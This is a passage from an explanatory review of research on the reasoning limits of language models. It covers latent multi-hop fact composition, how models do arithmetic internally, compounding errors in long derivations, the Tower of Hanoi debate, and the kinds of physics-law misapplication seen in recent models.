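A loop may not be necessary. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap in a standard 8-layer model by changing how the training data presented the facts. In a two-hop question, the second relation comes one position later than the relation in a single fact. They added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder that moved its relation to the second-hop position. The model then learned to answer questions about facts that had never appeared in chains. It failed when they left the chains out of training or applied the new format only to the facts missing from chains. So the model needed both worked examples of combining facts and a shared format to connect those examples to the other facts. The main experiment used only 200 entities, and it's unclear how to do the equivalent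 with ordinary web text.

The same failure occurs with ordinary sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added statements that combined facts in this way for some of the people to the training text, using nine combinations of formats. Accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent, but it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else in all nine versions.

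When Karmim and colleagues used only sentences that named the bridge person, accuracy stayed at 2 per cent. Sentences that left the bridge person out raised it to 54 per cent, which is odd because one might expect naming the person to help more. The model seems to have needed training on the task in the same form as the test, with the middle step missing. Even then, it learned to combine facts about particular people rather than to combine facts in general, since accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 per cent throughout.

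### Teaching a large model new facts

These are small models trained only on invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar experiment on finished models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They taught the models new facts by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included complete two-hop questions and answers about 450 other couples, to show the models what to do. The researchers then asked where the spouses of Russ and 242 other people were born.

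All the models had learned the individual facts, and they answered most of the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model fails because its layers hold the two facts in the wrong order. If that were the only problem, and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. They forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the first 12 layers on the first facts and only the next 12 on the second. Performance without written steps stayed close to chance. Training the model to produce the bridge entity in a middle layer didn't help either. Finding the bridge entity too late may account for many of the failures that Biran and colleagues repaired,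 but it can't explain the failures in this experiment.

Llama 3 8B did better on other versions of the task. It could combine two new facts when they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine a new fact with one from its original training. For example, the researchers taught it that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, then asked who created her favourite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions without writing any steps. It knew over 99 per cent of the new facts but only about 65 per cent of the old ones. Assuming it could succeed only when it knew both facts, it combined them in roughly 30 per cent of those cases. Because the new facts were invented, no document could have contained the answers, so this is good evidence that the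 model does some latent reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues were surprised that one old fact made such a difference, and they don't settle on a reason. The experiments on small models suggest that how the original training text used the fact matters. The old fact was the second hop in every successful pair, and the original text probably used a fact like Scala's creator in that role many times, in sentences that refer to the language without naming it. Facts learned only through fine-tuning hadn't been used that way. This fits Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that the failures occur because a model learns to represent the bridge entity as an output when it learns the first fact, in a form that doesn't work as an input for looking up the second. A written chain of thought avoids the problem because the model produces the name as a token and then reads it like any other word.

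### Right answers without composition

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it could link the song directly to Yoko Ono, because many articles about the song mention her, without identifying the performer. It could also guess a famous name that often follows "the spouse of". Or the training text could state the combined fact word for word, so the model would only have to recall that one fact.

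Biran and colleagues used two checks to remove easier cases. They asked each model to complete the prompt without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and without the performer ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If it answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question. These checks remove questions a model can answer through popular guesses or strong associations, but not those where it memorised the combined fact as a whole.

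A stricter test excludes every question whose first entity and final answer might have appeared together in the training text. If the two never occur together, the model can't have learned a direct link between them and has to go through the bridge entity. This test rules out the question about "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. It is hard to run because there is so much text to search, and developers of commercial models don't publish their training text. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of the success on real-world two-hop questions.

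Even when a model has not memorised the answer, it may not follow the two steps a person would. Khandelwal and Pavlick converted the internal values of Llama 3 3B into words, layer by layer, while it answered two-hop questions correctly. When the model was asked for the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the word "authentic" appeared in the middle layers before "auténtico" appeared at the end. But on questions about the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick usually found no trace of the director. For *Cape Fear*, for example, the model answered 1942 with no sign of Martin Scorsese in the earlier layers.

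They call these two kinds of processing compositional and direct. The direct kind was more common when roughly the same shift in the values would take any input of that type to its answer. The model's accuracy had little to do with which kind it used. Their method could have missed a bridge entity that the model represents in a less readable form, although a second way of decoding the values gave similar results.

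### Larger and newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured the gap in a wide range of models. They used four tasks with 100 examples each: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
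| Llama 3 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

The gap shrank as models got larger, unlike in Press and colleagues' results. The two studies used different questions and models, and Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts were short lists of examples instead of full questions. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and there was none between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. In the last two rows, the second model is a reasoning model that could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so those rows show how much writing helps and don't measure latent reasoning. More surprisingly, o4-mini still had a gap of 18 per cent.

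Questions that link unrelated facts measure recent progress more reliably, because few documents will contain the answer. One example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" He died at 86, so the answer is radon. In January 2026 tests of such questions without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. With three hops, their scores were 3.9, 7 and 34 per cent. With four, every model was at or near chance. The related Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7 per cent of the single hops right, so recall was not the obstacle, at least for that model. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8 per cent of the full questions correctly.

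Filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question, gave Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro some help in reaching their scores. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell to 46 per cent on two hops and 18 per cent on three. There is also a small chance that its scores are too high, because users can't turn its reasoning off. The test used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning could have gone unreported. The questions came from a limited number of templates, and the scores depended on which facts were chosen. On a set with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 per cent, while Gemini 3 Pro fell slightly.

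Models do much better when they can look up both facts at the same time than when a lookup depends on an earlier result. Gemini 3 Pro gave the right sum for 89 per cent of questions that asked it to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it was right only 36 per cent of the time. Similarly, after very long training, Wang and colleagues' small model could compare two entities using facts it had never seen in a comparison, but it could never chain such facts together. Many steps in a derivation are hard for the same reason, because they need the result of the previous step.

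Latent reasoning seems to appear late in training. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (November 2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu put all the facts in the prompt, so that the models had nothing to recall. Three sentences gave people's birth years, three more said that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and the last asked for a year. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, no model reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The best reached about 50 per cent, though most of its gain over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. Commercial models are much more capable. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-hop and three-hop questions when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question.

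The newest models can chain more facts. By a rough estimate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle up to four or five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. A looped design could produce a jump of this size, because it gives a model more than one chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, but test scores can't show whether Astra is looped.

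## Carrying out a long chain of algebra

A model that writes out its steps no longer has to chain facts inside the network, which it often fails to do, but it has to get every line right. Derivations in physics can run to dozens of lines, so even a small chance of error on each line can make a mistake somewhere in the derivation likely.

### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

Children learn to subtract by working through the digits from right to left, borrowing when necessary. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found no such method in the four models they studied. They gave the models bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer immediately. To find out which parts of the network mattered, they replaced internal values with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two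 answers changed.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the prompt. From about the middle of the network, the MLPs at that position build up the answer. Each MLP contains thousands of neurons. A neuron is a single value that becomes large for some inputs and then raises the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each arithmetic operation. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score of any number.

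Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to a simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points. It didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but in total the neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. So the model can get a sum wrong even when it has plenty of relevant rules. These results come from models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Models that split numbers into digits may calculate differently.

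### Learned procedures and fragile sums

A model also needs to know which calculation to do. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of that ability in the training text of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each of 80 questions, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest were simple mathematics problems that the models solved in writing, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

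The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For the mathematics problems the figures were 7 per cent and zero, although some of the answers appeared in other documents in the sample. The influential documents for these problems tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. Formulas or computer code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, even with different numbers.

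This suggests that models learn a general procedure from many examples, whereas they learn a fact from documents that state it. The sample covered only a small part of the training text, so Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that rarer documents outside it contained the worked answers, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Developers may be able to use this distinction in training. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train briefly on abstract procedural data.

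Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, complicate this picture, because arithmetic behaved more like recall than like reasoning in their experiment. The loss measures the prediction error that training reduces. Changing a model's parameters in some directions would raise the loss on nearly all text, while changing them in other directions would matter only for a few passages. Averaged over many texts, the loss curves sharply in the first set of directions and is nearly flat in the second. The researchers removed the flat directions from the MLPs in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B and tested what the model could still do.

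| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model worked out 80 and 160, then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the total as 220.

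Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, or that precise calculation may depend on parts of the network that few other tasks use. The bag of heuristics fits the second explanation well, since a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is unlikely to be much use in other tasks. Either way, the edited model still had the procedure but could no longer carry out one step of it reliably, and each line of a derivation needs both abilities.

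### Slips in symbolic algebra

Language models can also make mistakes when they rearrange equations. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) recorded early examples in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*. They gave models the premises and the final equation of 218 physics derivations and asked for the steps in between. In a derivation connected with the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, GPT-4 substituted one equation into another but left an integral sign on the left-hand side that it should have removed. It then got a standard integral wrong by a factor of 2π.

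Models may struggle with long derivations partly because the ones they learn from skip steps. Meadows and colleagues took their derivations from Wikipedia and had to add many intermediate steps by hand, in one case expanding a single step into four. Physicists can fill in such gaps because they have practised the missing steps, but a model that learns from published derivations seldom sees them.

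The researchers scored the derivations automatically by how closely the text matched a reference solution. On one common measure, GPT-4's faulty derivation got 81 out of 100, barely below the model's average of 84. A missing 2π changes very little of the text, so this kind of score can't detect it. Much newer models still make similar mistakes. In the water vapour problem of Ran and colleagues, for example, many runs neglected the factor 1/T.

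### Text as working memory

Writing steps down helps a model because the text serves as memory. Once the model has written an intermediate result, such as "Charleston has 80 sheep," later forward passes can read the number from the text.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long a chain of additions models can carry out reliably. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then a sequence of words whose numbers the model had to look up and add. The prompt contained all the knowledge and the complete plan, so the model only had to carry it out. Without written steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably handle more than six words. Reasoning models that wrote out their work did far better. The longest sequence each could add with at least 80 per cent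 accuracy was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in principle split an addition task into parts, which it can't do with most derivations. When each line depends on the one before, relying on written intermediate results also carries a risk, because the model can read a wrong result as easily as a correct one.

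### How small errors add up

Suppose that every step of a derivation has the same probability *p* of being correct. Suppose also that an error at one step makes errors at other steps neither more nor less likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probability that two steps are both correct is then *p* × *p*, and the probability that all *n* steps are correct is

P = pⁿ.

With 50 steps and *p* = 0.99, this gives 0.605, or about 61 per cent. With *p* = 0.999, it gives 95 per cent. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps a model can complete with a given probability of success *s*:

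n = ln s / ln p.

The last column of the table uses *s* = 0.5.

| Accuracy per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | about 6,900 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.9 percentage points to its score on a test of one-step questions, but it makes derivations ten times as long feasible. Models can therefore become much better at long problems while their scores on short tests barely change.

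Repairing errors has the same effect as avoiding them. If the model catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, a step leaves an error behind only when it goes wrong and the model misses it. The probability of that is (1 − p)(1 − c), so

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ.

If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step. These corrections raise its chance of completing 50 steps with no errors left from 61 to 95 per cent, assuming it never changes a correct line to a wrong one.

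### Why the error rate changes along the way

Compounding errors were an early argument that language models have a basic limit. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication and on dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. They suggested that language models can't properly compute functions made up of many simpler ones. The argument looks weaker now that models write long chains of thought, which provably widen the range of functions they can compute.

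The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. Sinha and colleagues gave models one word at a time and asked for the running total after each, without letting them reason first. Most models almost always got the first total right. But even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

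The decline could come from the difficulty of processing a longer text or from the model's earlier errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record contained only correct totals, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the less accurate the next answer became. A language model learns to continue text in the manner of what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models handled long texts better but were still susceptible to their own errors.

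Reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that they worked on each turn afresh, without referring back to the earlier totals. That would help less in a derivation, because each new line has to use the previous ones. The experiment also changed only the answers from earlier turns, so it doesn't show what happens when a reasoning model makes an error partway through its current chain of thought.

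Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula for long, repetitive tasks. At each step, attention must pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones, and it does so slightly inaccurately. The same parameters process every token, so the inaccuracies tend to point the same way and grow in proportion to the length of the task. The model produces a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. For a task of length *c*, the predicted accuracy is

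a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where *r* measures the noise, *q* is roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The next table compares this simple case with a constant 99 per cent accuracy per step, with *r* chosen so that the two agree at 50 steps.

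| Steps | Constant error rate | Accumulating inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 21% |
| 200 | 13% | 6% |

Under the second formula, a model is almost perfect on short problems and gets worse quickly on longer ones, even though it works the same way on both. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In one task, which is close to a simple chain of algebra, the model repeatedly multiplied a number by a given value and added another value. The formula usually fitted the results well, but it was off in some cases and failed completely in one. It has two adjustable numbers, compared with one in the constant-rate model, which makes a good fit easier. A version in which the inaccuracies don't reinforce each other fitted about as well, so the proposed mechanism is less certain than the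 shape of the curve.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which makes the best-known claim that reasoning models break down on long problems. They used puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

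Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles. From about eight disks, the reasoning models' accuracy fell towards zero. They also began to write shorter chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities.

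In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections. The first was that models might be cutting their answers short, since each listed move takes about ten tokens and some models had written that they would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. When asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, several models gave correct programs for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The second objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat without leaving an actor with someone else's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers to these cases as failures.

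The second objection was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from a revised version. The first objection explains less of the failure, because by Lawsen's own estimate a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point where the models failed. Shojaee and colleagues add that the models made wrong moves early on. With eight disks, the first typically came around move 40 of 255.

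In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller puzzle is harder because very few sequences of moves solve it.

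The two puzzles therefore test different abilities. River Crossing with a small boat requires a model to search for a plan, and it can fail within a few moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the plan is well known and models can write it as a program, so they fail mostly in carrying it out. A constant error rate doesn't describe these Hanoi failures well. If errors came at a constant rate and half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, Claude would have solved only 58 per cent of five-disk puzzles, far fewer than it did. Claude also made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Its scores stay near perfect for a while and then fall steeply, which looks more like Raju and Netrapalli's curve.

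### Catching the faulty step

If carrying out the plan is the problem, checking each move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model saw only what it needed for one move. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead, and it threw out replies with warning signs such as a wrong format. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree on the same wrong move, the vote picks the right one with probability

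1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, a single reply per move would almost certainly fail within a thousand moves. Requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million, giving a 99 per cent chance of completing every move. The actual run made no errors, and small models without special training in reasoning were enough. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that voting on the final total of a long sum hardly helped. Each attempt has had many chances to go wrong by then. Voting on every step stops an error before later steps can use it.

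Algebra is harder to check by voting. Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance what counted as one step, but someone deriving a formula must choose the next step. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it fails when a model usually drops the same factor of 2π.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) examines tasks closer to a derivation. In its benchmark, ProofGrid, models write proofs in logic, check them, fill in missing parts and reason with equations. The problems are abstract and fit on a few pages, so neither recalled facts nor output limits should matter much. A program checks each proof, allows small departures from the required format and reports the first real error.

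ProofGrid's results differ sharply from those of MATH-500, a set of competition problems graded only on final answers. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87 and 92 per cent on MATH-500, but they scored 35, 49 and 94 per cent respectively on one of ProofGrid's simpler proof-writing tasks. None of the 24 models tested solved the hardest tasks. The strongest often had a good overall strategy for a proof but made errors in the individual steps.

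Models also often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then correctly rejected the same step when asked about it on its own. This is encouraging for repair, because a model that can recognise its errors could in principle catch many of them. But it would first have to find the faulty line among many sound ones, which it doesn't have to do when asked about that line alone.

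## Applying a correct law where it does not hold

A solver can state a correct law, make no algebra mistakes, and still reach a wrong conclusion because the law doesn't cover the case, as with the pendulum released from 90 degrees.

Two studies from autumn 2026 describe such errors in current models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a team mostly from Yale University had physicists check six sets of physics questions and repair or remove the flawed ones, which left 462 questions. The team then looked for recurring mistakes on the 45 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, which are models with access to tools, on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The agents could write and run programs, and each took the whole set twice, once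 with web search and once without.

The misapplications in the two studies fall into four groups:

| What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| A condition of the law fails | A rule about the centre of mass, applied to fragments that land at different times |
| The dimension or convention differs | Five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem; a minus sign from a paper on a related quantity |
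| The wrong quantity goes in or comes out | Starting data from a paper instead of the prompt; a sum of reciprocals instead of a sum |
| The answer ignores part of the allowed range | A claim about superconductors that fails when electrons can't move |

Neither study counts how many errors belong to each group. The Yale team describes six cases in detail, and the errors don't look random. All four attempts contained the same mistake in five of the cases, and three of the four did in the sixth, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer in all six.

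Some errors in TheoPhysEval were of other kinds. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem when it could search the web, but wrongly rejected two as impossible when it could not. Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so another run might produce somewhat different errors.

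### The exploding projectile

The centre of mass of a system is the average position of its parts, weighted by their masses. When a shell explodes in flight, the forces between the fragments cancel, so the centre of mass continues along the shell's original parabola. *Motion of Exploding Projectile* (Rudin, 2012) demonstrates this with an animation in which one fragment stops in mid-air and drops straight down while the other flies on.

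In one of the Yale questions, GPT-5.6 Sol applied this law to the fragments' landing points in all four attempts. But the law describes where the fragments are at a single moment, and they can land at different times, so combining the landing points requires a further assumption.

A common homework problem shows how much this matters. In songoku's version, from the Physics Forums discussion *How far will a piece from an explosive projectile fly?*, a shell explodes at its highest point into two equal parts. One part falls vertically and lands 1,000 m from the cannon. The task is to find how far from the cannon the other part lands.

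A parabola is symmetric, so the intact shell would have landed at 2,000 m. The usual solution takes this as the average of the two landing points:

(1,000 + x)/2 = 2,000, so x = 3,000 m.

This is right if the first part starts falling from rest. But a part that the explosion drives straight down also falls vertically. Suppose the shell is 490.5 m up and moving at 100 m/s when it explodes, and that one part shoots downwards at 73.6 m/s. To conserve momentum, the other part must move upwards at 73.6 m/s and forwards at 200 m/s. Each part lands when its height reaches zero:

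490.5 − 73.6t − 4.905t² = 0 gives t = 5 s for the first part,

490.5 + 73.6t − 4.905t² = 0 gives t = 20 s for the second.

In 20 seconds the second part travels 4,000 m forwards, so it lands 5,000 m from the cannon, not 3,000 m.

Ten seconds after the explosion, when the intact shell would have hit the ground, one part is lying at 1,000 m and the other is passing the 3,000 m mark. Their average position is 2,000 m, as the usual solution assumes. But the second part is still 736 m up and has another 2,000 m to travel.

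### A different dimension or sign

Many formulas in physics depend on the number of dimensions. In three-dimensional space, the gravitational pull of a small body falls as 1/r², because it spreads over a sphere whose surface grows as r². With four dimensions of space, the surface would grow as r³ and the pull would fall as 1/r³, so doubling the distance would reduce the pull to an eighth instead of a quarter. A formula that is correct in one setting can be badly wrong in the other, even though the two formulas look almost the same.

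One TheoPhysEval problem concerns a black string, which is like an elongated black hole, in a four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find the Page time, roughly the moment when the entropy of the radiation stops growing, by comparing the areas of two kinds of minimal surface. An earlier paper solved a similar problem in five dimensions, so an expert would look up its equations, adapt them to four dimensions and solve them numerically. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

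With web search, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Chandra and colleagues count this among the errors that an expert might have found obvious. Without web search, both models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash calculated the lengths of shortest paths instead of minimal areas. Lengths would have been right with one dimension fewer, where a minimal surface is a curve.

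Signs cause similar trouble because they often depend on a convention. Physicists usually write the change in a gas's internal energy as Q − W, where Q is the heat it takes in and W is the work it does on its surroundings. Chemists usually write Q + W, where W is the work done on the gas. If a gas takes in 100 joules of heat and does 30 joules of work, both conventions give an increase of 70 joules. A solver who takes the formula from one and the sign of W from the other gets 130 joules.

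In a Yale question about the spectral action, which physicists calculate from the eigenvalues of an operator, three of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts included an extra minus sign. The sign came from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. It is correct in that paper but not in the calculation the question asks for.

### The right physics with the wrong quantity

Another TheoPhysEval problem describes heavy particles in a fluid with two vortices that circle each other. The task is to find the size of the areas from which the particles drift into certain stable patterns of motion. The answer depends on the particles' initial velocities, and the prompt specifies that they start at rest relative to the rotating vortices. The prompt also links to a paper on a similar flow. With web search, Opus 5.5 used the initial conditions from the paper instead of those in the prompt. It did not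 make this error without web search.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake in a question about sodium light passing through two slits. In all four attempts, it used a wavelength that the question had explicitly ruled out. Its answers were otherwise equivalent to the correct expression.

The wrong quantity can also appear at the very end. One question concerned vacuum diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Each diagram has a symmetry factor, which corrects for counting equivalent arrangements more than once. All four attempts found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, which is 192, but the attempts gave

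1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 = 35/384, or about 0.09.

In an ordinary calculation, physicists divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so they usually do need the reciprocals. That may be why the model added them here, though *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* doesn't propose a reason. The paper describes this and the sodium question as failures to keep track of what a question supplies and what it asks for.

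### Cases that the answer leaves out

A general claim is false if it fails in any case it covers. One Yale question asked about a material in which electrons can hop between neighboring atomic sites, with a parameter *t* that sets how easily they hop. All four attempts accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. But the question explicitly allowed *t* = 0, where no electron can move. Electrons can still form pairs, which is one ingredient of superconductivity, but the pairs can't carry a current.

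In another question, GPT-5.6 Sol left out the complex phase of the numbers that describe how particles respond to light. One attempt stated outright that it was treating these numbers as real. As a simplified illustration, suppose the strength of an interaction depends on the real part of the product of two such numbers. If their sizes are *a* and *b* and their phases are α and β, the real part is

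ab cos(α + β).

When both phases are set to zero, this equals *ab*, which is positive, but other phases can make it zero or negative. In the actual question, leaving out the phases likewise removed terms that can change the sign of the interaction and the points where it is zero.

These errors are easy to miss because the answer is correct for most allowed values. Testing the superconductor claim at *t* = 1 would not reveal the exception at *t* = 0.

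### Reciting a concept and using it

In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models could both describe a concept and apply it. They took 140 multiple-choice exercises from a Chinese linear algebra textbook and translated them into English to reduce the chance that models had seen them. When OpenAI's GPT-4o failed an exercise because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the concept involved, and in most cases it did so accurately.

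One example used the Rational Root Theorem. If a polynomial with integer coefficients has a root p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For instance, 2x − 3 = 0 has the root 3/2, where 3 divides the constant term and 2 divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly. But when an exercise swapped the numerator and denominator, the model reasoned as if they had not been swapped and gave the wrong answer.

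The researchers asked about concepts only after a model had failed, so the results show that a model can recite a concept without being able to apply it, but not how often this happens. For a broader test, they had another model write quizzes about the textbook's concepts and kept 1,110 after filtering. They gave a model credit only if it correctly answered the original quiz and three versions with the answer options shuffled.

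| Model | Original quiz | All four versions | Original, majority vote | All four, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3% | 45.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8% | 20.3% | 70.9% | 46.8% |

Gao and colleagues take the drops as strong evidence that the models rely on superficial patterns. The scores without majority voting are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a model that ignores the order of the options is less likely to get four versions right than one. If each of Qwen's answers had an independent 74.3 per cent chance of being correct, it would get all four right only 31 per cent of the time, less often than it did. Majority voting over repeated attempts removes much of this randomness but still leaves a drop of 11 to 26 points. But shuffling mainly tests whether a model is sensitive to the order of the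 options, not whether it can apply a theorem.

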